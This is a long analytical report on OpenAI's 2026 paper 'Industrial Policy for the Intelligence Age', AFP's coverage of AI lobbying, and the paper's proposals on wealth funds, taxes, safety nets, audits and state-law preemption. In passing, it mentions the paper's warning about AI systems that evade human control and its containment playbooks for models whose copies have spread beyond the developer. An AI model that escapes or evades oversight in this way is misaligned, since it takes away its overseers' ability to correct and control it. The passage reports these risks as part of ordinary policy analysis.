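# OpenAI's 2026 industrial policy paper and the AI industry's campaigns to influence regulation and public opinion

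## The paper, the AFP report and the question they raise

OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, is one of a handful of frontier developers, along with Anthropic, Google and Meta. These firms build the most capable general-purpose AI models. On 6 April 2026 OpenAI published a 13-page paper, "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age: Ideas to Keep People First", about how governments might tax and regulate advanced AI and share out the wealth it creates. On 25 April the news agency AFP used the paper as its first example in a story about AI companies courting officials and the public in the United States and Europe.

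OpenAI presented the paper as the start of a debate, while AFP treated it as part of an influence campaign. In this report, an influence campaign is an organised effort by a company or industry to change what officials decide or what the public believes. The term does not imply covert disinformation, since such a campaign can consist entirely of signed policy papers, registered lobbyists and declared political donations.

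### What OpenAI published

Industrial policy is deliberate government action to shape which industries grow and who gains from them. Subsidies for chip factories are a familiar example. OpenAI extends the term to cover welfare benefits, working hours and the auditing of AI models. OpenAI justifies this in *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, a newsletter it sent out the same day. It argues that the case for leaving markets alone is strong in normal times, but that governments should step in when a new technology creates opportunities and risks that existing institutions cannot manage. The paper itself calls for "an even more ambitious form of industrial policy", in a passage that TechRadar's *OpenAI says AI could mean a 4-day week* quotes.

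The newsletter lists twenty ideas, eleven about the economy and nine about safety and governance. One is a public wealth fund, a state-run investment fund whose returns go to citizens. Another is an adaptive safety net, with benefits that expand automatically when a measure of job loss passes a set threshold and shrink again afterwards. The list also includes outside audits of the most powerful models. The list mostly concerns the United States, as The Decoder noted, although OpenAI writes that the solutions must ultimately be global.

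All twenty ideas rest on OpenAI's forecast that superintelligence is coming, its word for AI that outperforms the most capable humans even when they have AI to help them. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) noted that no such software existed yet. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained the timing at an online launch event, transcribed in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026). He argued that progress was speeding up, that extremely capable models would arrive quite soon, and that the public and its leaders would make better decisions if they had longer to debate the consequences first. He also acknowledged that OpenAI might be wrong and might "hit some wall". The panel at the event gave March 2028 as the company's official goal for an automated AI researcher, a system able to do AI research itself.

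Accounts of who wrote the paper differ slightly. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, attributes it to OpenAI's global affairs team, which deals with governments. The company's newsletter credits its policy and research teams jointly. At the launch, OpenAI researcher Adrien Ecoffet said it was the first policy document he had actively worked on and that the work took months. The difference somewhat affects how to read the paper. Researchers who expect their own models to upend the economy have an obvious reason to write it, and a global affairs team shares that reason but also has a professional one, because its job is to deal with governments.

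In the accompanying announcement, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI called its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and invited others to refine or challenge them. To support this work, it offered fellowships and research grants of up to $100,000, up to $1 million in credits for using its models, and a new venue in Washington, the OpenAI Workshop, to host discussions from May. By 9 June it had received more than 400 responses and had stopped taking submissions while it reviewed possible grant recipients.

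### OpenAI's position that spring

Six days before it published these ideas, OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round at a valuation of $852 billion. When it announced the round, OpenAI (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users and $2 billion in monthly revenue. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), $35 billion of the $50 billion Amazon had pledged depended on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone.

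OpenAI's leaders disagreed on when to list. The day before the paper came out, The Information reported that Altman wanted a listing as early as the fourth quarter, while Sarah Friar, the finance chief, doubted that the company would be ready in 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Leaders At Odds Over IPO Plans*. Two days after the paper, Friar told CNBC that individual investors would get a portion of the shares. The listing might value the company at up to $1 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI will reserve portion of IPO shares for retail investors* (2026). Ghaffary and Lipschultz (2026) reported that OpenAI filed confidentially with the US securities regulator on 8 June. Anthropic had done the same a week earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026).

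OpenAI's legal structure complicates claims about its profit motive. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. On 28 October 2025 it turned that subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must advance a stated mission and consider interests beyond those of its shareholders. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the corporation's directors. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the holdings at the time of the change: 26% for the Foundation, roughly 27% for Microsoft, and the remaining 47% for current and former employees and investors. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the board's chair, valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion, which implies about $500 billion for the whole company. Five months later, investors paid a price based on a valuation of $852 billion.

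OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. A company with that duty can hardly ignore who gets the money, so the paper fits the mission well enough. But the Foundation also grows richer as the share price rises, and it holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the price increases more than tenfold after 15 years. Its duty and financial interest therefore align on anything that makes OpenAI more valuable, including favourable regulation.

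AI regulation was being debated in both the United States and Europe. In Washington the main dispute was over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Congress had twice declined to preempt state AI laws, but the White House and OpenAI still favoured the idea. In a separate statement on AI progress, OpenAI argued that almost all uses of today's technology should carry minimal new regulatory burdens and should not face a "50-state patchwork". It treated superintelligence separately, as a different school of thought from the one that regards AI as a normal technology. Readers of the April paper could easily miss this distinction, because the paper concerns superintelligence, while the dispute over state laws was about rules for current AI.

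Congress seemed unlikely to pass anything. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026), published four days after the paper, contrasted the grand plans of Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, with lawmakers' poor record on privacy and social media. A decision looked closer in Brussels, where the European Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments, were negotiating the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the EU's AI Act. Pliauškaitė, of the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reported that the talks on 28 April ended without agreement, despite hopes that they would be the last. The negotiators reached a provisional deal in May, according to *Neural Network* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

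### What AFP reported

AFP's story appeared three days before those talks failed. In *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic*, Rojas (2026) reported from Paris that AI developers were stepping up efforts to win over officials and the public while governments weighed rules for the technology. The first example is OpenAI's paper, and the second is the company's purchase of the technology talk show TBPN. Rojas also cites a count of more than 3,500 federal lobbyists working on AI. Lobbying is the direct attempt to persuade officials and legislators, usually through paid staff or hired firms. The story also covers Leading the Future, a pro-AI campaign with a $100 million fund for the 2026 midterms. It operates through a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them.

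AI companies are also lobbying in Europe. Mistral, a French AI start-up, had just taken a 22-point plan for faster AI development to Brussels, and its co-founder Arthur Mensch is close to President Emmanuel Macron. Charles Thibout, a political scientist in Strasbourg, describes such friendships as "privileged channels" into government. Margarida Silva of SOMO, a Dutch nonprofit that studies multinational companies, compares the firms' methods with those of the oil and tobacco industries but says AI companies have far more money. She calls lobbying on this scale a threat to democracy when it obstructs regulation in the public interest.

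This is good evidence that the companies were trying to influence regulation and public opinion. The story offers much less evidence that they succeeded, and some of its details suggest they did not. Preemption had failed twice, and polls showed Americans still sceptical of AI's benefits. Alexandra Iteanu, a Paris lawyer who says the firms are "spending a fortune", also says lawmakers "are not fooled". Rojas quotes three people, all from outside the industry, and includes no response from any company. The firms were also not all asking for the same thing, since Rojas notes that Anthropic had built its message around safety and tighter regulation.

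Rojas also places the paper in the context of OpenAI's troubles. Days earlier, a public backlash had made the company halt plans for a sexually explicit chatbot, and families of teenagers were suing it over harm and suicides that they linked to ChatGPT. Goldman notes that a long New Yorker investigation into Altman's trustworthiness came out on the same day as the paper. The dates give little support for the idea that the paper was a response to these troubles. If Ecoffet's recollection is right, the drafting began well before the chatbot backlash, so the backlash could at most have affected the day of release.

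### Jobs, and a gap in AFP's account

One sentence in the AFP story does not fit the story's leading example. Rojas writes that the firms insist AI will be a force for good, "not a destroyer of jobs or an existential threat for humanity". But OpenAI opens the paper by listing the dangers it foresees, in a passage that Cyber Daily's *OpenAI ponders the risks created by AI* (2026) quotes at length. The list begins with the risk "of jobs and entire industries being disrupted" and includes AI systems that evade human control. OpenAI also warns that the economic gains may concentrate in a few firms "like OpenAI".

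OpenAI (2025) had already written that "some jobs will disappear" in a workforce blueprint six months earlier. At the launch event, Altman talked about a world in which AI does most of today's intellectual work and governments would probably have to tax that work instead of human income. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, called workers' fear of replacement the elephant in the room. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has gone further than either. Business Chief's *Why OpenAI thinks AI Investment Could Reshape the Economy* quotes his warning that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

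AFP's sentence may be true of other companies, or of advertising aimed at consumers, but Rojas quotes no company statement to support it. It is wrong, or at least too simple, as a description of OpenAI's message in April. The company told the public roughly that the disruption may be severe, that the benefits will far outweigh it, and that good policy can take care of the people who lose out. OpenAI was still reassuring the public, but it admitted the danger. It also hedged, since several of the measures would take effect only if the disruption arrived, and Altman conceded at the launch that perhaps "no change at all is required".

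OpenAI's warning that its product may wipe out industries is some evidence of good faith, since a company that only wanted to soothe people would probably not volunteer it. But the warning also implies that the product is powerful, which can attract investors. Allen and VandeHei (2026), in *Sam's superintelligence New Deal*, the column that carried Altman's launch-day interview, observe that he has every reason to talk the technology up to raise more money at higher valuations. The warning is therefore weaker evidence of good faith than it would be in an industry where bad news about the product drives investors away.

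### Two readings

On the more generous reading, the paper is a serious contribution to a debate that governments have neglected. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* judged it more visionary and comprehensive than anything public bodies had yet produced, but advised readers to be wary of the source. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank who formerly led AI policy at a United Nations office, told Goldman that most governments still treat AI as a technology problem when it is a structural change in the economy. Governments may have neglected the debate less than this suggests. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, agreed that OpenAI deserved credit for putting the ideas on paper, but said that she had heard all of them in the Senate's AI sessions in 2023 and 2024. She found no mechanism for carrying them out.

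Less generous readers see the paper as a way to gain goodwill and steer regulation. The New Republic thought it looked designed to appeal to Democrats, who had a good chance of winning the midterms. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, linked it to rising competition and the coming share sale. Goldman also reports the bluntest criticism, from Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He argued that changes this large need hard political work and will not simply emerge as an alternative to ordinary regulation, so publishing the ideas without that work amounts to "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism".

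These readings are compatible. Allen and VandeHei, whose employer Axios has a licensing and technology agreement with OpenAI, called the paper as much corporate strategy as policy. Velasco took it seriously as agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions people discuss rather than how a particular vote goes. She also said that OpenAI had largely helped define the constraints under which it would operate. Her worry resembles what political scientists call regulatory capture, where regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Even a sound idea can have that effect if the company that proposed it also controls which parts become law.

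OpenAI's motives are hard to observe from outside, but its spending and lobbying leave records. Leicht suggested that the industry use its political money and lobbying skill to help pass an agenda like the one in the paper. He added that the paper's vagueness and timing did not make him optimistic.

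## What the paper proposes for jobs, taxes and incomes

OpenAI gives no tax rate, fund size or timetable for any of its eleven economic proposals, and its most precise figure is a 32-hour working week. But it gives enough detail to work out roughly who would pay, who would make the decisions and how OpenAI itself would fare.

### The public wealth fund

The fund is meant to include people who own no shares. It could make long-term investments in AI companies and other businesses that use AI. Citizens would share in the returns "regardless of their starting wealth or access to capital", as quoted in The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*.

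OpenAI leaves the question of "how to best seed the Fund" to joint talks between government and the industry, which Nemitz (2026), in *The Doublespeak in OpenAI’s ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’*, reads as a voluntary arrangement. The Next Web (2026) reported that AI companies would contribute part of the initial money, and Quartz's *OpenAI’s policy roadmap proposes ways to share AI wealth and support workers* also described a fund that AI firms would seed, but OpenAI did not promise this. Its wording would equally fit a levy on AI companies, a gift of shares, or a fund financed by government borrowing. OpenAI also leaves open who would run the fund and who would set the payments.

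How much people would receive depends mostly on the fund's size. A $1 trillion fund, for example, could pay out 4% a year, a cautious rate that should let a diversified fund roughly keep pace with inflation. That would come to $40 billion a year, or about $118 for each of 340 million people. Paying everyone $1,000 a year would take $340 billion, which at the same rate would require a fund of $8.5 trillion. US workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to Prospect, so even those payments would replace less than 3% of the country's pay.

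Later proposals for public stakes in AI companies vary widely in size. In June Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a $7 trillion fund that would hold a 50% stake in the largest AI companies, according to his Senate office's announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. A 4% payout from the fund would come to about $820 a person. Altman has suggested giving the US government 5% of OpenAI, according to a Financial Times report cited in Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit*. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, that stake would be worth $50 billion, and a 4% payout would come to about $6 a person. According to the same article, Anthropic had endorsed similar ideas six months before OpenAI's paper.

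If AI shifts income from workers to shareholders, a fund that owns shares can pass some of it back, and it will have most to pay out when profits are high. But this only works if the profits go to companies whose shares the fund owns and share prices hold up. In a July article on plans for an AI fund, Fortune (2026) asks what would happen if AI companies turned out to be unprofitable and their shares fell. Salvaggio objects that OpenAI's version would tie social programmes to the industry's success. A government that sends out cheques based on AI profits would also have a reason to be lenient with AI companies.

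### Alaska, Norway and Altman's 2021 levy

*No "New Deal" for OpenAI*, a critical essay published the same day as the paper, points out that OpenAI proposes no equivalent to the laws that finance Alaska's and Norway's public funds. It notes that Alaska's constitution dedicates 25% of the state's mineral royalties to its Permanent Fund and that Norway taxes oil profits at about 78%. Alaska's fund pays residents a yearly dividend, and Norway's oil revenue has built the largest fund of its kind in the world.

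Alaska is the closer model, because Norway uses its fund to support the government's budget and does not send cheques to citizens. American state funds also commonly spend on public services. Those of Texas and New Mexico have mainly paid for education, according to a June article in Fortune (2026).

For both oil funds, the state owned the oil, or had clear rights over it, before any company extracted it. An AI fund would lack that advantage because AI companies' profits are not generally regarded as public property. A government would have to tax those profits, buy shares in the companies or persuade the companies to hand some over. Canada's national pension fund avoids this problem by investing compulsory contributions from workers and employers, as the Hoover Institution observes. An AI fund that relied on such contributions would depend on wages, which OpenAI expects AI to squeeze.

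In his essay "Moore's Law for Everything", Altman (2021) proposed an American Equity Fund. Each year, companies above a certain valuation would give the fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and private landowners would pay it 2.5% of their land's value in dollars. The fund would distribute cash and shares annually to every citizen over 18.

Altman put the value of US companies at about $50 trillion and private land at about $30 trillion, and expected both to double within a decade. He then took off 15% for the effect of the tax itself, which leaves $85 trillion in companies and $51 trillion in land. A 2.5% tax on that total would raise $3.4 trillion a year, or $13,600 for each of 250 million adults, close to his figure of $13,500.

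In the essay, Altman also addressed some obvious ways to avoid the tax. A test based on American revenue would cover companies that moved abroad, and private companies with more than $1 billion in revenue could let the tax build up for a limited number of years until they went public. He wanted to phase the tax in, with the full rate applying only after the economy had grown by 50%.

At a valuation of $1 trillion, OpenAI would owe $25 billion a year under the full levy. It could pay in new shares instead of cash, which would reduce existing shareholders' stakes. After ten years at the full rate, the shares it had handed over would amount to about 22% of the company.

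Altman's 2021 plan named a rate, although he offered it "in the spirit of a conversation starter", much as OpenAI describes its 2026 ideas. That the newer paper is exploratory therefore does not explain why it names no rate. A likelier explanation is that an individual can suggest a figure more freely than a company about to sell shares, because investors would have to account for it in the share price.

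The kind of tax has also changed. In 2021 Altman argued against relying on taxes on profits, because companies can disguise profits, defer them or move them offshore. OpenAI's 2026 list includes corporate income tax and omits the levy on market value. The difference matters a good deal to OpenAI, which had $13 billion in revenue in 2025, according to Quartz, and has yet to prove that it can turn a profit. It would owe a levy on market value at once, at least under the full rate, but would owe no tax on profits until it made some.

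### Shifting taxes from labour to capital

The case for changing the tax system begins with Social Security, the US public pension and disability programme. Employers and employees each pay 6.2% of wages towards it, up to an annual cap. If a company replaces an employee on $60,000 with software, Social Security loses $7,440 a year. The government can tax any savings that become profit for the company or its AI supplier, but corporate tax goes into the general budget, not Social Security.

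Nationally, if AI left total wages 5% below the 2024 figure of roughly $12 trillion, workers would earn $600 billion less a year and Social Security would lose up to $74 billion a year. The loss would be smaller if some of the affected workers earned more than the cap on taxable wages.

OpenAI lists Social Security, Medicaid and SNAP as programmes at risk. Medicaid provides health cover for people on low incomes, and SNAP helps them buy food. Of the three, only Social Security is funded by payroll taxes. Medicaid and SNAP rely mainly on general revenue, but falling pay would hurt them too, because personal income tax is the largest part of federal revenue and most of it comes from wages. Economists outside the industry are working on the same problem, including Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

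OpenAI suggests several possible remedies, which Angelo (2026) quotes in full in *Sam Altman’s big pitch to fix the big AI mess*. Policymakers could raise taxes on "capital gains at the top" and on corporate income, or introduce "targeted measures on sustained AI-driven returns". They could also explore "taxes related to automated labor".

Investors and employees would pay higher capital gains tax when they sold shares, and many of OpenAI's could sell theirs after a listing. Higher corporate tax would apply to every profitable company, including those with little connection to AI. To tax AI-driven returns, officials would first have to separate them from the rest of a company's profit. The paper refers to "sustained" returns, which suggests that OpenAI would spare companies whose gains are recent or brief, but it does not define the term.

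A tax on automated labour is the hardest to design. Suppose one company replaces ten clerks with software, while a new competitor uses the same software and never hires clerks. A tax on layoffs would hit only the older company. A tax on the software would treat them equally, but it would also hit a third company whose clerks use the software to do their jobs better. OpenAI does not say which tax it prefers, or whether the employer or the AI supplier should pay. Either way, the tax would make OpenAI's products more expensive compared with human labour.

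OpenAI pairs these taxes with "wage-linked incentives" for companies that retain and retrain workers, modeled on existing research tax credits. The credits would reduce revenue, and some of the money would go to companies that had no plans to lay anyone off. The paper gives no rates for the taxes or the credits, so nobody can tell whether the package would raise money overall.

### An automatic safety net

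OpenAI proposes a safety net with a permanent part and a temporary one. The government would first make sure that existing programmes, such as unemployment insurance, work quickly and at scale. It would then prepare a temporary package that starts automatically at "pre-defined thresholds", a phrase quoted in Research Live's *OpenAI encourages employers to convert AI efficiency gains into employee benefits*. The package could include more generous unemployment benefits, fast cash payments, training vouchers and wage insurance, which covers part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job.

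An advantage of automatic rules is that Congress would not have to pass a new law during a crisis. But OpenAI sets no thresholds and does not say who would pay. Under a hypothetical rule, the package could start when the three-month average of the national unemployment rate reaches 5% and stop when the average falls below 4.5%.

| Month | Unemployment rate | Three-month average | Extra help |
|---|---|---|---|
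| March | 4.0% | 4.0% | Off |
| April | 4.3% | 4.1% | Off |
| May | 4.7% | 4.3% | Off |
| June | 5.1% | 4.7% | Off |
| July | 5.5% | 5.1% | Threshold passed |

The government publishes July's figure in early August, so the first payments could go out about four months after unemployment began to rise. A rule based on a single month would have reacted to June's figure, but it would also start and stop payments by accident more often. At 5.5% unemployment, about 9.4 million people would be out of work. An extra $300 a week for each of them would cost about $12 billion a month. The $40 billion a year from a $1 trillion wealth fund could pay for little more than three months of that.

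A national threshold can also miss serious damage. If 500,000 customer service workers lost their jobs and found no others, the national unemployment rate would rise by only about 0.3 points. The estimated effect of AI in April was even smaller, with Quartz citing a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI substitution had raised unemployment by 0.16% over the previous year. OpenAI partly anticipates this problem, since its suggested measures include signs of displacement in particular regions and industries.

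*The Social Contract OpenAI Wrote Without You*, an essay by a university librarian, cites an Anthropic analysis that found little effect on unemployment so far but some evidence of slower hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI. People who have never had a job usually cannot claim unemployment insurance, so making it more generous would not help them, though cash payments or training vouchers might.

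Lawmakers would also have to decide whether the cause of the unemployment matters. In its newsletter, OpenAI describes support that expands when "AI-driven disruption" passes a threshold, but the unemployment rate does not distinguish layoffs caused by AI from those caused by high interest rates. A rule that ignores the cause would make the package a general programme for recessions, which may be a good thing. If officials have to show that AI is responsible, they will need evidence held mostly by employers and AI companies, and disputes over it could delay payments.

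### Shorter hours, portable benefits and care work

OpenAI wants employers, rather than the government, to provide "efficiency dividends". When AI cuts a company's costs, some of the savings would go to its staff, for instance as larger pension contributions or help with healthcare and childcare. NDTV's *OpenAI Proposes Four-Day Workweek To Harness AI Productivity Gains* also mentions benefits bonuses linked to productivity.

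The paper's best-known proposal on working hours is a four-day week. OpenAI proposes incentives for employers and unions to run temporary pilots of a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, on condition that output and service stay the same. If a pilot succeeded, the employer could make the shorter week permanent or let staff save up the freed hours as paid leave.

The condition is demanding because people who go from 40 hours to 32 must produce 25% more per hour to keep output the same. An employer who achieves that gain could instead keep the 40-hour week and get the same output from 80 people rather than 100. If they earn $60,000 each, that saves $1.2 million a year. An incentive would have to offset much of that saving to change the employer's decision, and OpenAI does not say how large it should be or who would provide it. Employers who struggle to recruit might need a smaller incentive.

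OpenAI also wants workers to have a formal say in how their employers introduce AI. It argues that staff know best how their work gets done, so they should help choose where to use AI first, starting with dangerous, repetitive or exhausting tasks. It also says AI should not add to workloads, reduce autonomy or undercut fair pay. The proposal contains no procedure for settling disagreements. As *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* notes, OpenAI never mentions collective bargaining, through which unions can force an employer to negotiate. Nemitz contrasts the workweek pilots with the 35-hour week in Germany's car industry, which is based on binding agreements with unions. Without similar agreements, management would still make the final decisions about AI, including on uses that replace people.

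OpenAI proposes portable benefits, which are accounts for healthcare, retirement savings and training that would follow people between jobs, into education or into a business of their own. They address a particularly American problem, since many people in the United States get health insurance and a pension plan through their employer and can lose both when they lose their job. OpenAI does not say who would pay into the accounts while the holder had no employer, which is when they would matter most. Filling that gap would probably take public money.

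OpenAI expects what it calls the "care and connection economy" to absorb displaced workers if investment improves training, wages and working conditions. The term covers childcare, eldercare, education, healthcare and community services. OpenAI also suggests a "family benefit" that would recognise caring for relatives as economically valuable work and that people could combine with part-time employment or study.

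Governments already pay for much of this care work, so a large expansion would depend on the tax changes. One million new care jobs at $40,000 a year would cost $40 billion in wages, equal to the whole annual payout of the hypothetical $1 trillion fund. OpenAI gives no figure for either the jobs or the benefit. A software developer who became a care assistant might take a large pay cut, which wage insurance could soften temporarily.

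### Access to AI and the power to run it

Under the heading "Right to AI", OpenAI compares access to AI with literacy, electricity and the internet. It wants affordable access and training for workers, small businesses, schools, libraries and communities that lack them, with some free or low-cost options. In an infrastructure blueprint published the previous September, OpenAI (2025) had already linked to an article in which its head of policy called access to AI tools a right.

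Governments could meet such a right by building public computing facilities or by paying for people to use commercial products. A California bill, SB 1047, would have taken the first approach, for start-ups, researchers and community groups, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. A recent federal broadband subsidy took the second, and 23 million households lost their support when it expired, according to *No "New Deal" for OpenAI*. If the government bought each of those households an AI subscription at a hypothetical $20 a month, it would spend $5.5 billion a year. That is nearly a quarter of OpenAI's annual revenue at its spring 2026 rate of $2 billion a month, though competitors would presumably win some of the business.

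Two other proposals would encourage people to use AI in new settings. One would give workers small grants, model contracts and shared office services to help them start AI-based businesses. Salvaggio calls this proposal a product pitch and finds no stated role in it for state or federal government. The other would create a network of laboratories that use AI to generate and test scientific hypotheses. OpenAI wants to spread them across universities, community colleges, hospitals and regional research centres rather than concentrate them in a few elite institutions. Public money would presumably pay for most of the laboratories, which would need AI models from a company such as OpenAI.

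To expand the electricity grid quickly, OpenAI suggests partnerships between government and business, which could use investment credits, subsidies or equity stakes to make finance cheaper. The Decoder reports that OpenAI wants these partnerships to protect taxpayers from commercial losses and lower households' energy costs. OpenAI also wants a "narrow federal authority" to speed up long-distance power lines when they serve the national interest. The company was already pressing for more electricity before it wrote the paper. In a statement on an earlier submission to the White House, it called electricity "a strategic asset" and cited its own estimate that the first $1 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure could add more than 5% to economic growth over three years.

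Alongside the public support, OpenAI says data centres should "pay their own way on energy so that households aren't subsidizing them". The two are compatible only if regulators divide the costs carefully. If a utility builds a $1 billion power line mainly for a data centre and recovers the money from all its customers, the data centre could pay every bill it receives and households would still be covering part of a line they did not need. Virginia has passed legislation that requires data centres using 25 megawatts or more to pay for the extra capacity themselves, according to *No "New Deal" for OpenAI*. OpenAI proposes no such rule. Nemitz adds that OpenAI does not call for data centres to disclose their energy use, and without that disclosure outsiders could hardly check whether they were paying in full.

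### How OpenAI would fare, and what came before

Few of the proposals were new. Quartz found that many of them had circulated in Washington for years, usually among progressive lawmakers. *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* claims that each one matches an earlier bill that failed. This goes too far, because by its own account the robot tax has no bill number, and several of the ideas resemble programmes that already exist.

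| Proposal | Direct effect on OpenAI | Similar bill or programme |
|---|---|---|
| Public wealth fund | Costs money if AI companies have to seed it | President Trump's February 2025 order to plan a national fund |
| Higher taxes on capital | Costs money once the company or its investors have taxable gains | Wealth-tax bills, which never got a committee vote |
| Taxes on automated labour | Costs money, directly or through lower demand | No federal bill |
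| Data centres that pay their own way | Costs money | Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's bill to make data centres develop their own power |
| Faster grid expansion | Brings infrastructure | A limited federal power to approve transmission lines, dating from 2005 |
| Right to AI | Brings customers | The expired broadband subsidy |
| Help for AI-based businesses | Brings customers | Federal microloans for small firms |
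| AI-equipped laboratories | Brings customers | A federal pilot that gives researchers computing power |
| Adaptive safety net | Neutral | Extended unemployment benefits, which since 1970 have started automatically in states with high unemployment |
| Portable benefits | Neutral | Senator Mark Warner's 2019 bill |
| Efficiency dividends and 32-hour pilots | Mostly neutral | Bills for a 32-hour week, which never reached a floor vote |
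| Worker voice | Mostly neutral, though it could slow some sales | The PRO Act on union rights, which passed the House and died in the Senate |
| Care work | Neutral | The care provisions of the Build Back Better bill, which failed when one senator withdrew support |

"Neutral" here covers only direct costs and sales. OpenAI would pay some of these costs, like any other employer, and it would benefit if a stronger safety net made the public more willing to accept AI. That benefit could be large, but nobody can quantify it.

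OpenAI is more specific about the help it wants with electricity than about the money it might owe. It names credits, subsidies, equity stakes and a new federal power for the grid, but it gives no source of money for the wealth fund and lists tax options without choosing one. But it also gives some working detail for the safety net and the 32-hour pilots, from which it would gain little directly.

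Several of the costly ideas do not need an act of Congress. OpenAI could pledge shares to a future fund, as its chief executive later suggested, or agree with utilities to pay the full cost of the power lines its data centres need, but it does not commit to either in the paper.

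## What the paper proposes for regulating AI, and what OpenAI has asked lawmakers for

OpenAI has been advising lawmakers on AI regulation since 2023. The nine safety and governance proposals in the second half of its paper are easier to judge than the economic ones because readers can compare them with what the company has already asked lawmakers for.

### The nine safety proposals

The proposal for audits would affect OpenAI most directly. In its summary of the paper, OpenAI asks for common standards, a network of auditors, and preparation for a future in which a "narrow set of highly capable models" must undergo audits before and after release. The set would include only models that pose national security risks. OpenAI does not say in the summary whether any existing model poses such risks, so the requirement could take effect immediately or never, depending on who decides which models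 qualify.

OpenAI also wants a system for companies to report AI failures, misuse and near misses to the authorities. Near misses can expose a fault before it hurts anyone, but a company has little reason to publicise its own. The summary describes the system as a way for companies to "share information", which could mean either a voluntary scheme or a legal duty.

Containment playbooks are plans for limiting the harm from an AI system that is dangerous or out of control. Such a plan would have to settle, for example, who may order a data centre to shut a model down, and what to do once copies have spread beyond the developer's control. Governments and developers would probably have to write the plan together, since governments have the legal powers and developers know the models. OpenAI also proposes tools to detect misuse of AI in cyberattacks and biology, and a "trust stack" that would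 let people verify what an AI system has produced or done without giving up their privacy.

The paper proposes encouraging frontier developers to adopt governance structures that make them accountable to the public interest. OpenAI can argue that it already has one, because a nonprofit appoints its directors. The proposal would therefore mean little change for OpenAI and more for Google and Meta, which are ordinary companies.

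The remaining proposals are mainly for governments to carry out. OpenAI wants legal and technical limits on how governments use AI, with stronger oversight. It also wants a global network of AI institutes to share information about risks, coordinate tests and respond to crises, and formal ways for a representative group of the public to influence how AI systems behave. A government could organise those consultations, but only the developer can change the model, and the summary contains no promise to follow the public's choices.

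The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Welcome to the Machine*, a free-market critique of the paper, still praises the limits on government use. The think tank sees government as a greater danger than private firms in AI, and it objects that OpenAI's plan as a whole would expand the federal role.

Several of the duties for developers had already appeared in SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. As Salvaggio points out, the bill called for outside audits of frontier models, incident reports, safety protocols before release and protection for whistleblowers. OpenAI opposed it and lobbied Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. According to Nemitz, the company argued that the bill threatened AI's growth and could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state.

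SB 1047 would also have made developers liable for catastrophic harm, and none of the paper's twenty ideas involves liability. OpenAI could sincerely want audits and still reject a bill because of its liability rules, but then its support for a bill would depend on liability rather than on audits or reports.

### From licences to relief from state laws

OpenAI once asked for stricter rules than any in its 2026 paper. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that a new federal agency should license the most powerful models and revoke the licences of developers that broke safety standards. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes OpenAI as openly advocating licensing at a time when governments were assembling for their first AI safety summit. Under a licensing system, a developer has to wait for permission, and the government can refuse it. Licences can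 also protect established companies, because a start-up has to satisfy the same agency before it has any income.

By 2025 OpenAI was writing mainly about growth. *AI in America*, the Economic Blueprint it published that January, compared AI with the car, which Europeans invented and Americans turned into a mass industry. The paper predicted that AI would help reindustrialise the United States.

Two months later OpenAI answered a White House request for advice on a national AI strategy. It sought relief from state AI laws and proposed that developers cooperate with the federal government voluntarily. It also described the technology's rapid progress, writing that the cost of using a given level of AI fell about tenfold every 12 months and that the price of processing a fixed amount of text had fallen about 150-fold between early 2023 and mid-2024. OpenAI concluded that American developers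 needed freedom to innovate. Eighteen months later it cited rapid progress as a reason for mandatory rules.

### How preemption works

OpenAI wanted relief from state AI laws through federal preemption. Under the US Constitution, federal law prevails where it conflicts with state law, and Congress can also write a clause that bars states from regulating a subject at all. If a state then sues a developer under its own AI law, the developer can argue that the clause covers that law. If the judge agrees, the state cannot enforce the law, even if federal law imposes no similar duty.

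Deadlines for reporting serious incidents show how federal preemption could change state rules. California gives developers 15 days, and from January 2027 New York will give them 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A developer that operates in both states has to be ready to meet the shorter deadline. If Congress set a national deadline of 30 days, for example, New York could keep its 72 hours as long as the federal law allowed stricter state rules. If the law preempted state rules, developers everywhere would have 30 days, and regulators in both states would learn of incidents later than under their own laws.

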